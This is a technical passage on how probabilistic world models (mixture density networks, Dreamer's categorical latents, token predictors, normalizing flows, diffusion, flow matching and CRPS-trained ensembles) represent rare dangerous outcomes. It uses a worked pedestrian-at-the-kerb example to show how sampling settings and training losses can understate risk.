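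Residuals also need sorting by situation, because pooling them can hide a dangerous mode. Suppose that 1% of the recorded moments involve a pedestrian at the kerb, and that 2% of those pedestrians step out. Only 0.02% of all residuals then come from the dangerous mode, far fewer than the 0.27% that a correct Gaussian would place beyond three standard deviations, so the total would not look unusual. Among the moments with a pedestrian at the kerb, the share is 2%, and the excess is obvious. Pooling can also produce heavy tails even though each situation is Gaussian, if the model gets the variance wrong in some situations.

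An engineer can fit a single Gaussian and a mixture of two Gaussians to the residuals from one kind of situation and compare them. Wang, Jegelka and colleagues chose the number of components with the *Bayesian information criterion*, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. For 100 residuals from the false alarm, the improvement in fit is about 243 points and the penalty for three more parameters is about 14, so the criterion clearly favours the mixture. For the missed danger, no statistical test can help unless the sample includes some pedestrians who stepped out.

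Some failures come from the software rather than the bell curve. Programs often impose a minimum on the predicted spread to keep the calculation stable, so it helps to count how often predictions sit at that minimum. In an earlier version of CLARA, the minimum forced the spread of one pressure forecast to 0.68 hectopascals at one hour, when the typical error was 0.35. Predicting the difference between the two pressures, instead of each pressure separately, reduced the forecast error for that difference by 40–67%. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can also take arbitrary values for inputs unlike its training data. Residuals from familiar situations will not reveal this.

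The most direct check is to calculate the risk figure twice, first with the model's Gaussian noise and then with each random draw replaced by a standardised residual from a similar recorded situation, rescaled to the predicted spread. For the missed danger, 1,000 recorded residuals would include about 20 from pedestrians who stepped out, so the estimate would rise from 1.5 in 10 million to about 2%. With several variables, residuals from the same moment have to be drawn together to preserve the dependence between them. If the two figures lead to different decisions, the Gaussian is not good enough for that risk question, even if it predicts well on average. If they agree, that result covers only outcomes common enough to appear among the residuals.

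## Choosing a model that states probabilities

If using the recorded residuals leads to a different decision than using a Gaussian, the world model needs a transition distribution that can have more than one mode. Several families of model can represent separate futures and still give the probability, or probability density, of any particular next state, which is called the state's *likelihood*. Engineers train these models to maximize the likelihood of recorded transitions, and can then calculate the likelihood of outcomes that were not in the training data. Likelihoods are harder to calculate with diffusion models and other generators that mainly produce samples.

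### Mixture density networks

A *mixture density network* replaces the single bell curve with a weighted sum of $K$ bell curves, its components:

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\big(s_{t+1};\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k\big)$$

The network calculates every weight $\pi_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ from the present state and action, and the weights sum to 1. To draw a next state, a program picks a component with probability $\pi_k$ and then draws from that component's Gaussian. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the weighted sum of the Gaussian densities, averaged over recorded transitions. According to *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026), programs need to calculate this loss in logarithms throughout, especially when the weights are very unequal or the variances are small. The weights are very unequal when one component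 represents a rare danger, because that component's weight is close to zero.

Christopher Bishop proposed mixture density networks in 1994. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built the system in *World Models* around one, and much of the present field builds on that work. Their system compressed each frame of a racing game into 32 numbers, and a recurrent network with a mixture output predicted the 32 numbers for the next frame. A controller that used only the compressed frame averaged 632 points. A controller that also used the recurrent network's memory averaged 906, which was enough to solve the task.

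The pedestrian at the kerb shows what the extra component adds. Suppose 1,000 recordings contain 980 pedestrians who stayed near 0 m and 20 who ended up near 5 m, with a spread of 0.3 m around each position. For each recording $y$, the fit calculates how far each component accounts for it, a quantity known as the component's *responsibility*:

$$\rho_k=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}$$

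Once one component sits near the kerb and the other in the road, the responsibilities are practically 0 or 1. The road component's weight is its average responsibility, $20/1000=0.02$, and its mean is the average position of those 20 people, 5 m. The probability of anyone being beyond the danger threshold of 4 m is then

$$0.98\times\Pr(Z>13.3)+0.02\times\Pr(Z>-3.33)\approx 0.02$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The mixture recovers the 2% that the single Gaussian put at 1.5 in 10 million. Its precision depends on the 20 examples, which leave a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

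Training does not always give each mode its own component. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, show a mixture in which one component stretches over two real modes, so that the model degenerates into a single Gaussian. Rare modes are vulnerable because each component learns only in proportion to its responsibility, $\rho_k$. For one variable, the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's mean is $-\rho_k(y-\mu_k)/\sigma_k^2$. If a pedestrian steps out in 2% of recordings, the component for that outcome gets about 2% of the training signal, and 36% of batches of 50 recordings contain no example of it. Chen and colleagues divide each component's gradient by its weight, which multiplies the signal for a 2% component by 50, and also correct for its variance. Their method converged up to ten times faster than training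 with the usual loss.

A component can also shrink onto a single recording. The density at the centre of a Gaussian grows without limit as its spread approaches zero, so shrinking lowers the loss even though the component then describes only that recording. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) sets a minimum spread to prevent this. Its network has eight components with full covariances for four variables, which takes $8\times(1+4+10)=120$ outputs. The paper's method also penalises spreads that are wrong on average and adjusts the temperature of the mixture weights during the first half of training. However, in the experiments of *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019), mixture density networks still lost modes after regularisation.

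The engineer has to choose the number of components in advance. In *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models*, Sedlmeier, Kölle and colleagues (2021) trained 130 networks with between 2 and 50 components on a platform game with no randomness. They hid the player's action in half of the time steps, so that four next states were possible. The steps with several possible futures were easier to tell from the others when the network had more components. They also warn against counting modes from the weights, because two identical components with weights of 50% each look like an even choice between two futures but describe only one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the components differ, separated the two kinds of step at every number of components tested.

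These results suggest starting with more components than the expected number of modes, then removing some if the likelihood of held-out data does not fall. However, Sedlmeier and colleagues tested only whether a network represents several futures, not whether its component weights match how often those futures occur. For a rare danger, it is worth training from several random starting points and comparing the dangerous component's weight across runs. A weight of 2% in one run and 0.1% in another suggests that the risk figure depends more on the optimiser than on the data.

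### Categorical latent states

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn by practising inside a world model. Since DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), that model has represented separate futures with discrete variables. Its latent state at each step is a list of 32 variables, each taking one of 32 classes. A recurrent network keeps a memory $h_t$ of the past. In training, an *encoder* selects the classes $z_t$ using the memory and the current image $x_t$, while a *predictor* gives probabilities for them from the memory alone. In a rollout there is no image, so the program draws the classes from the predictor's probabilities and feeds them back into the memory.

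The loss adds the errors in reconstructing the image, reward and end of the episode to a penalty for disagreement between encoder and predictor:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q_\phi(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\big\|\,p_\phi(z_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

Here $q_\phi$ is the encoder's distribution, $p_\phi$ is the predictor's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. DreamerV2 trains the predictor faster than the encoder on this term, to avoid changing good representations to match a poor predictor.

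The predictor does not receive the next image, so it has to match the encoder's distribution averaged over every image that might come next. An average of categorical distributions is also categorical. Suppose the pedestrian has a 2% chance of stepping out, and the encoder gives "in the road" a probability of 95% if the pedestrian steps out and 1% if the pedestrian stays. The average is $0.98\times0.01+0.02\times0.95=2.9\%$, which one categorical variable can represent exactly. Averaging a Gaussian centred at 0 m with another at 5 m gives two peaks, which no single Gaussian can match.

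In DreamerV2's tests, categorical variables beat Gaussian ones on 42 of 55 Atari games, lost on 8 and tied on 5. Hafner and colleagues say they do not know why, and offer the averaging argument as one of several hypotheses. The scores measure how well the agent played, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's probabilities.

The averaging argument also applies only to one variable at a time. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, state that their successor, DreamerV3, uses a factorised predictor to make sampling fast:

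$$p_\phi(z_t\mid h_t)=\prod_{i}p_\phi(z_t^{i}\mid h_t)$$

Given the memory, the program draws each variable independently, which keeps the output small. 32 variables with 32 classes each need 1,024 probabilities, while a full joint table would need about $10^{48}$. But an average of two factorised distributions is usually not factorised. Suppose one variable records whether the kerb is empty and another records whether someone is in the road, and that in reality both are true 2% of the time and both are false the other 98%. Independent draws make both true only 0.04% of the time, and they put the pedestrian in both places or neither in 3.9% of draws.

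The memory carries dependence from one step to the next, so the factorisation loses only the dependence that remains between variables within a step once the memory is known. Training also weakens this remaining dependence, because the penalty encourages the encoder to choose representations that a factorised predictor can predict, for example by recording the pedestrian's position in a single variable. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (Meo, Lică and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that some dependence remains. It compares a video model that predicts each variable independently with a version that fills in the variables over several rounds, taking earlier choices into account. The second version reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video from 153 to 48 in simulated mazes, and from 228 to 199 on real video. Its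 predictor was also a more powerful network, so modelling dependence may not account for the whole gain. Because later rounds revise earlier choices, the likelihood of the finished frame is no longer a simple product.

Training can distort the probabilities too. In DreamerV3, the KL term has no effect on training at any step where it is below 1 nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Suppose the pedestrian is the only uncertain thing in the scene, the encoder always recognises what happened, and the predictor gives stepping out a probability $p$. When the pedestrian stays, the KL term is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is below 1 nat for any $p$ up to 63%. When the pedestrian steps out, it is $-\ln p$, which stays above 1 nat until $p$ reaches 37%. Only the pedestrians who step out then affect the predictor, and they push $p$ from 2% up to 37% or more. The distortion disappears if the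 rest of the scene always contributes more than 1 nat, as a busy scene may do. DreamerV3 also mixes each set of class probabilities with 1% of a uniform distribution, so no class has a probability of exactly zero. This minimum probability keeps training stable, but it is not an estimate of how often anything happens.

Another failure leaves the variables unused. *DreamFormer* (2026), a paper on a world model for robot manipulation, describes an encoder that settled early in training on a single class for each of its 64 variables. The penalty is a sum over the variables, so doubling their number had doubled its strength. Engineers can detect this failure by measuring how often each class occurs across different scenes.

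Anyone judging a "Dreamer" model needs to know which version it is, because only the categorical versions give the probability of the next latent state directly. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, say that the architecture of earlier Dreamers could not fit complex real-world distributions. Their Dreamer 4 replaces categorical states with continuous representations, which it predicts using flow matching, a relative of diffusion that generates samples by removing noise. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) mistakenly lists Dreamer 4 among the categorical models. Dreamer 4 was still the newest version on Hafner's website at the end of November 2026, and Hansen and Wang follow its recipe in *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* for a model of 210 control tasks. Categorical states remain in research use, as in *Building World Models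 from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), which compares DreamerV3 with two recent variants.

### Predicting tokens one at a time

A world model can keep discrete variables and drop the independence assumption. It first converts each image into a short sequence of *tokens*, which are entries in a learned vocabulary. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts each token from the past and from the tokens already chosen for the same image:

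$$p_\theta(z_{t+1}\mid \text{past})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta\big(z_{t+1}^{k}\mid z_{t+1}^{1},\dots,z_{t+1}^{k-1},\ \text{past}\big)$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any joint distribution. In the kerb example, the model assigns probability 2% to the first token indicating an empty kerb. Given that token, it assigns probability 100% to the second indicating someone in the road. The joint probability is 2%, and no future has the pedestrian in two places. The training loss is the sum of $-\ln p_\theta$ over the recorded tokens. The model samples tokens one at a time in the same order, which makes long rollouts slow.

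Not every model with tokens uses the chain rule. *Smaller World Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Robine, Uelwer and Harmeling, 2020) divides each observation into a 6 by 6 grid of tokens and predicts all 36 with separate probabilities in a single pass. The model is small and fast, but it makes the same independence assumption as DreamerV3. The simplest way to tell whether a model uses the chain rule is to check whether its code feeds each sampled token back in before drawing the next one in the same frame.

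Converting images to tokens loses information before the model predicts anything. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2024) compares two token-based models on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Each token is one of 1,024 entries (10 bits). The older model, IRIS, encodes every frame separately, and with 16 tokens (160 bits) it failed to reproduce the hardest 1% of test frames accurately. The newer model, Δ-IRIS, encodes only what has changed unpredictably since the last frame, and with 4 tokens (40 bits) it made only minor errors on its own hardest frames. When Micheli and colleagues replaced Δ-IRIS's predicted tokens with random ones, the landscape and the effects of the player's actions stayed correct, but cows appeared and disappeared incoherently. The tokens in Δ-IRIS therefore carry the random part of the future, which is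 the part a risk estimate needs.

Small objects are the easiest to lose in the conversion. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss gave too little weight to the ball, which occupies a single pixel. A finite vocabulary can also cut off the tail of a distribution. If the longest braking distance that the tokens can express is 50 m, the model can't assign separate probabilities to longer ones. Engineers can test for both problems without making predictions, by encoding and decoding recordings of known hazards and checking that the hazards are still there.

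### Temperature and truncation

The program that draws samples often changes the model's probabilities. *Temperature* $\tau$ raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely outcomes more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and a temperature above 1 does the reverse. *Truncation* removes unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the most likely ones whose probabilities add up to 95%. The table shows the effects of both on a pedestrian who steps out with probability 2% in a single draw, and on one who does so with probability 0.2% at each of ten steps.

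| Sampling rule | 2% in a single draw | 0.2% at each of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ($\tau=1$) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $\tau=0.7$ | 0.38% | 0.14% |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| $\tau=1.5$ | 6.9% | 15% |
| Keep the top 95% | 0 | 0 |

The same setting distorts the risk more when the danger is spread over many steps, because the probability at each step is smaller. A model with shorter time steps can therefore give a lower risk estimate for the same pedestrian.

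Developers use these settings because even a small error rate per token can affect most rollouts. A rollout of 50 frames with 64 tokens each takes 3,200 draws. If each draw has a 0.1% chance of producing a nonsensical token, 96% of rollouts contain at least one. Truncation removes most of these errors and makes the video look better, but it removes unlikely tokens whether they are unlikely because the model is wrong or because accidents are rare.

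Mixture density networks have two temperatures, one for the weights and one for the spread of each component. *An Interactive Musical Prediction System with Mixture Density Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes adjusting both as very important for useful musical predictions. In risk assessment, a low temperature on the weights suppresses rare modes, and a low temperature on the spread shortens the tails. Ha and Schmidhuber saw the effect of a low temperature in a world model of a game where monsters throw fireballs at the player. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model stopped shooting. An agent trained there got a perfect score in the model but did worse than random play in the real game.

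Rollouts used to estimate risk should be sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation, unless a test against recorded frequencies supports another setting. A higher temperature can help find accidents, but each rollout then needs a weight equal to its probability at temperature 1 divided by its probability at the higher temperature. The default sampling settings of a program written to produce attractive video are worth checking first.

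### Normalizing flows

A *normalizing flow* states a probability density for continuous variables without choosing a number of components. It draws Gaussian noise $u$ and transforms it into a next state with an invertible function, $s_{t+1}=f_\theta(u;s_t,a_t)$. The density follows from the rule for a change of variables:

$$\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\log\mathcal{N}(u;0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial u}{\partial s_{t+1}}\right|,\qquad u=f_\theta^{-1}(s_{t+1};s_t,a_t)$$

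The determinant accounts for stretching, so the density halves where the function spreads the noise over twice the volume. During training, we pass recorded next states backwards through the function and maximise this expression. To sample, we pass noise forwards. A flow can represent skewed shapes and dependence among all the variables, and its likelihood is exact. But each layer must have an inverse and a determinant that is quick to calculate, and the noise must have as many dimensions as the state. Li and colleagues used a flow as their model for planning in Flappy Bird, so the approach can support good decisions in an environment with images.

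Separated modes are difficult for a flow because its function is continuous. Gaussian noise has no gaps, so a continuous function of it always leaves some probability between the modes. For the pedestrian, the function has to map the lowest 98% of the noise to the kerb and the highest 2% to the road. The boundary is at $u=2.05$, where the noise has a density of 0.048. Halfway across the gap, at 2.5 m, the true density is about $10^{-15}$. To match it exactly, the function's slope at the boundary would have to be the ratio of the two densities, about 40 trillion.

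A trained network has a much gentler slope. If the slope is at most 10, the noise must change by at least 0.3 units to cross the 3 m between the edges of the two groups. An interval of that width at the boundary contains about 1.5% of the probability, nearly as much as the whole dangerous mode. With a slope of 100, the figure is about 0.15%. This failure appears as a thin trail of samples between two clusters, where there are no recorded outcomes. Whether the trail matters depends on the hazard. In the kerb example, sampled pedestrians at 2.5 m would be a nuisance, but for the robot that passes an obstacle on the left or the right, the trail runs through the obstacle and each sample in it counts as a collision. Starting from a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single one can remove the trail, but the modeller then has to choose the number of components after all.

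### What the likelihood allows and what it misses

An engineer can use the likelihood to compare models by their *held-out log score*, the average of $-\ln p_\theta$ over recorded transitions not used in training. Lower values are better. The score is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. An engineer can also add up the values along a recorded accident to see how improbable it was under the model, and find the step at which the probability fell. For a single step, the probability that a mixture assigns to crossing a threshold can be calculated from a formula, with no sampling noise.

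Over a longer horizon, the probability of a dangerous event can seldom be calculated with a formula, because it is a sum over every trajectory that leads to the event. With eight components at each step, there are more than a billion possible sequences of components over ten steps. Practitioners usually estimate the probability by sampling rollouts instead, as with any other model.

A good log score does not guarantee a good risk figure. The table gives the expected scores of four models of the pedestrian.

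| Model | Held-out log score (nats) | Probability beyond 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| True mixture | 0.313 | 2.0% |
| Weight of the road component ten times too small | 0.341 | 0.2% |
| Both spreads 20% too wide | 0.343 | 2.0% |
| Single Gaussian with the correct mean and variance | 1.147 | 0.000015% |

The score clearly shows that the single Gaussian is a poor model. But it ranks the model that understates the danger tenfold slightly above the one whose risk figure is right, because 98% of the recordings are of pedestrians who stayed at the kerb. Restricting the score to recordings from hazardous situations helps, as it did with residuals. If only 1% of recorded moments involve a pedestrian at the kerb, averaging over all of them reduces the penalty for the tenfold error from 0.028 nats to 0.0003.

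In high dimensions, a model's likelihood can be almost unrelated to the quality of its samples. Suppose a program draws from an excellent video model 1% of the time and produces pure noise the other 99%. It gives any real frame at least a hundredth of the likelihood that the excellent model does, so its log score worsens by at most $\ln 100=4.6$ nats per frame. Spread over the 12,288 values of a small colour image, that is 0.0004 nats each, which is easily hidden by the differences between ordinary models. Yet 99% of the sampled frames are noise, so any accident rate counted from them is useless. Good samples can also come from a model with poor likelihood. A model that replays its training recordings produces flawless samples but gives almost no likelihood to a new recording. A model that has dropped the dangerous mode still produces convincing video of pedestrians standing at the kerb,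 even though it gives almost no likelihood to the dangerous outcome.

Log scores are also comparable only between models that predict the same quantity in the same units. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres changes the score by 4.6 nats per variable without changing any forecast. For models that predict in latent space, each encoder defines its own quantity. If an encoder has collapsed to one class per variable, as in DreamFormer, the next latent state is perfectly predictable. The predictor's log score is then close to the best possible, even though the state contains no information about the pedestrian.

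## Choosing a model that produces samples

Many world models, including the diffusion models behind most generated video, turn random noise into a possible future without readily giving its probability. An engineer can therefore estimate the probability of an accident only by counting how many sampled futures contain one. This estimate is informative only if the model produces each kind of future as often as it really happens, which is a stricter requirement than producing convincing futures.

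### Diffusion

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from data. During training, a program takes a recorded next observation $x_{t+1}$, adds Gaussian noise with a randomly chosen standard deviation $\sigma$, and trains a network $D_\theta$ to recover the original. The network also receives the noise level and the past observations and actions. Its loss is the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|D_\theta(x_{t+1}+\sigma n,\;\sigma,\;x_{\le t},\;a_{\le t})-x_{t+1}\right\|^2\right]$$

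where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, trained a world model called DIAMOND with this loss.

Squared error leads a network to predict an average, and here it is the average of all next observations that could lie behind the noisy one. Under heavy noise nearly every future qualifies, so the average is a blend. Under light noise only futures close to the noisy observation qualify, and the average is close to a single one of them. To draw a sample, the program starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in steps, from $\sigma$ to a smaller $\sigma'$:

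$$x\;\leftarrow\;D_\theta+\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,(x-D_\theta)$$

Each step moves the sample towards the network's current average. The last step, with $\sigma'=0$, outputs that average.

Take the pedestrian again, this time ignoring the spread around each position, so that the outcome is exactly 0 m with probability 98% and exactly 5 m with probability 2%. Let $w$ be the probability that a noisy position $x$ came from someone in the road. Bayes' rule gives

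$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{0.02}{0.98}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{5x-12.5}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and a perfect network outputs the average $5w$. The table follows two draws through five noise levels. Their early positions are mostly noise, so a value of 50 m does not describe a place where anyone could be standing.

| Noise level (m) | Draw A: position | Draw A: predicted average | Draw B: position | Draw B: predicted average |
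|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.0 | 0.14 | 50.0 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 0.18 | 25.1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.27 | 12.7 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.24 | 5.5 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.00 | 3.9 | 4.78 |
| 0 | 0.0 | | 4.8 | |

At first both averages are close to the overall mean of 0.1 m. They separate as the noise falls, and one draw ends at the kerb while the other ends in the road.

With infinitely many tiny steps, the highest 2% of starting values end up in the road, which is the right share. With fewer steps the share is too low, even though the network is perfect:

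| Noise levels used (m) | Steps | Draws ending beyond 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0% |
| 20, 5, 1 | 3 | 0.24% |
| 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 | 5 | 0.85% |
| Ten levels from 20 down to 0.9 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Continuous | no limit | 2.0% |

This happens because each step moves towards an average calculated at the previous, higher noise level, where the kerb dominates. A large step carries the draw too far towards the kerb before the next average can correct it. The figures depend on the noise levels used, so the practical test is to add steps until the frequency of the dangerous event stops changing. Sharp images are not evidence that there are enough steps, since nearly all the draws in the three-step version are clear pictures of somebody at the kerb.

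### Flow matching

*Flow matching* reaches the same goal by learning a direction of travel. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, use the common straight-line version. It joins a noise sample $\epsilon$ to a recorded outcome $y$ by the line $z_\tau=(1-\tau)\epsilon+\tau y$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. The velocity along this line is $y-\epsilon$, and a network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it from a point on the line and the present situation $s$:

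$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|v_\theta(z_\tau,\tau,s)-(y-\epsilon)\right\|^2\right]$$

To generate a future, the program starts at a fresh noise sample and follows the predicted velocity in small steps until $\tau=1$.

Many training lines cross at any point, and the network learns their average velocity. For the pedestrian, the average at the start is $0.1-\epsilon$, so one full-length step puts every sample at 0.1 m. With several steps, the velocity can change along the way as one outcome becomes more plausible than the other. With Gaussian noise, the average velocity and the diffusion model's average outcome can each be calculated from the other, so flow matching's samples also depend on the number of steps.

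### DIAMOND and the game of Boxing

DIAMOND was the first system in which an agent learned by practising inside a diffusion world model while still collecting experience. Alonso and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. It scored 1.46 times the human level on average, the best result at the time for an agent trained entirely inside a world model. Newer systems, such as Dreamer 4, which uses flow matching, have scaled up the approach.

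Alonso and colleagues studied how many denoising steps a world model needs. In Boxing, the agent controls the white player and the game controls the black one. With a single step, the model drew the black player as a blur, because the best single prediction is an average over all the moves the player might make. With several steps, it drew a sharp player in one position. The white player was sharp in both cases because the model receives the agent's action, so it has nothing to average over. One step was enough in Breakout, where transitions are predictable. They chose three steps for every game.

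The form of the training target also mattered. An older type of diffusion model learns to predict the added noise. When noise dominates the input, its network can do well by copying that input, which gives the sampler very little information about where to start. With ten or fewer denoising steps per frame, the older type drifted from realistic Breakout frames as its errors accumulated. DIAMOND's network has to predict the clean image when noise dominates, and its rollouts remained stable for 1,000 frames, even with one step per frame.

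None of this shows that the black player's moves occur at the right rates, because Alonso and colleagues judged the frames by eye and the agent by its score. A model can also get behaviour wrong when it is rare in the recordings. A larger version, trained on 87 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike, let players jump again in mid-air because the recordings contained too few attempts for it to learn that a second jump does nothing.

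### Generators that use a single pass

Running a network several times per frame is slow. Older generators need only one pass to turn noise into an outcome. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) learns to compress data into a noisy code and decode it, then makes new samples by decoding random codes. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. The multimodal model in WIMLE also works in one pass.

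Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a limit on all such generators. The limit depends on the generator's *Lipschitz constant* $L$, its steepest slope: if the noise changes by one unit, the output changes by at most $L$. Suppose the true outcomes form two groups a distance $d$ apart, with probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at least one half. The total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the true one is then at least

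$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)+\frac{d}{2L}\right)-\lambda$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This is greater than zero for every finite slope, and it holds in any number of dimensions. The argument made above for normalizing flows is a special case.

With the pedestrian's positions 5 m apart and a slope of 10, the bound is 0.94 percentage points. The generator's probability for some event is therefore wrong by at least that much, which is almost half the probability of stepping out. If both positions were equally likely, the bound would be 9.9 points, a fifth of the probability of either. The bound for a rare mode is thus smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the mode's own probability. Raising the slope to 100 lowers the pedestrian's bound to 0.12 points, but developers often restrict the slope to keep training stable. Gaussian noise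 passed through a function of limited slope also cannot produce a heavy tail, which is one reason to consider heavier-tailed noise.

The theorem doesn't determine where the misplaced probability goes. Salmona and colleagues trained three kinds of generator on 50,000 samples from two equally likely Gaussians, centred at −10 and 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The VAE filled the gap between the modes with samples. The GAN kept the gap clear but lost parts of the modes, and when the team limited its slope to 1, it concentrated on one mode. For risk assessment, losing a mode is usually worse than filling a gap, because someone will investigate a false alarm caused by samples in the gap, but not an accident that never appears in the samples.

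The diffusion model reproduced both modes. It avoids the limit because it runs its network repeatedly and the slopes multiply, so five passes with a slope of 10 each can reach a combined slope of 100,000. But on images of handwritten threes and sevens, the diffusion model generated both digits in the wrong proportions, which Salmona and colleagues describe as a known weakness of such models.

The training loss helps explain this. Under light noise, each noisy observation clearly belongs to one mode, so the network learns almost nothing about how common the modes are. It has to learn the proportions under heavier noise, where getting them wrong raises the loss only slightly. Suppose a network has learned that 0.2% of pedestrians step out instead of 2%. At the highest noise levels, it predicts an average of 0.01 m instead of 0.1 m, and its expected squared error rises from 0.490 to 0.498. Correcting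 this tenfold error in the risk would therefore reduce the loss at those noise levels by less than 2%.

### Ensembles trained on the CRPS

Another kind of one-pass generator, made popular by weather forecasters, is an ordinary forecasting network with random noise injected into its layers. Running it several times produces an ensemble of forecasts. Unlike the Gaussian networks in the ensembles described earlier, the members of this ensemble share one set of parameters and differ only in their noise.

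The training loss is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. For a single variable with forecast distribution $P$ and observed outcome $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second rewards spread, and without it every member would converge on the median. In training, a program estimates both terms from $M$ members:

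$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|x^{(j)}-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x^{(j)}-x^{(k)}|$$

The divisor $M(M-1)$ corrects for the small size of the ensemble.

CRPS is a proper scoring rule, but it penalises the omission of a rare mode only slightly. A correct forecast for the pedestrian has an expected score of $0.196-0.098=0.098$ m. A forecast that always puts the pedestrian at the kerb has an expected score of 0.100 m, because it is wrong by 5 m in 2% of cases. Omitting the rare mode therefore raises the expected score by 0.002 m, exactly as much as doubling its probability to 4% would. The log score would penalise the omission without limit.

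A world model predicts many variables, and the usual loss is the average of the CRPS for each one. Each term in that average depends only on the forecast for one variable at one time, so combining the variables differently across futures does not change the loss. If the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a forecast in which the side is redrawn at each moment scores as well as one in which each future keeps to one side. Greenbury and colleagues state formally that the averaged score is proper for the marginals but not for the joint distribution. A trained ensemble may still get the dependence right, since a single draw of noise affects all the variables in a forecast together, but the loss does not reward this. Some scoring rules do reward correct dependence, and they need to be tested separately.

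### Coverage on four physical systems

Greenbury and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute compared latent flow matching with CRPS-trained ensembles on four simulated systems, each on a grid of 64 by 64 points. The systems were a swirling fluid that gradually smooths out (advection–diffusion), a buoyancy-driven flow (Navier–Stokes), a chemical reaction that forms spots and spirals (Gray–Scott) and a quantum fluid stirred by a laser (Gross–Pitaevskii). Both kinds of model had about 80 million parameters and trained for up to 23.5 hours on four GPUs. The flow-matching model took 50 steps per sample and worked in a compressed latent space, as such models commonly do to save computation, while the ensemble predicted the original grid.

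The team compared intended and actual coverage for intervals from 5% to 95%. The table gives the average gap for a forecast from a true starting state.

| System | CRPS-trained ensemble | Flow matching in latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Advection–diffusion | 4 points | 2 points |
| Navier–Stokes | 12 points | 28 points |
| Gray–Scott | 20 points | 18 points |
| Gross–Pitaevskii | 4 points | 24 points |

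Flow matching's intervals were much too narrow on the Navier–Stokes and Gross–Pitaevskii systems. Over 100-step rollouts, coverage generally got worse for both methods, and the ensemble's advantage became more consistent. Retraining with new random seeds and with newly simulated data did not change the overall comparison.

Most of the difference came from the latent space. When Greenbury and colleagues trained flow matching on the original grid, its coverage became broadly comparable to the ensemble's. When they compressed the Navier–Stokes data by a factor of 24 instead of 6, coverage fell further. Ensembles trained in latent space lost little coverage on three systems, but the ensemble collapsed on the Gross–Pitaevskii system. Their autoencoder, the network that compresses and restores the data, was trained only to reconstruct individual fields accurately, which does not require the latent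 space to preserve the spread of possible futures.

Adding steps to the flow-matching sampler usually improved its coverage and barely changed its average error, which fits the pedestrian calculation. An engineer who tuned the number of steps on prediction error alone would choose too few. Similarly, in some ensemble runs, coverage worsened while the loss on held-out data was still falling, so the team used a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises missed outcomes to choose which version to keep.

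The ensemble is faster in use, taking about 15 milliseconds per sample compared with 650 to 715. A risk estimate that needs 100,000 forecasts would take 25 minutes instead of 18 hours or more. Flow matching is faster to train, because the ensemble has to run its network eight times for every example and takes about seven times as long to go through the data.

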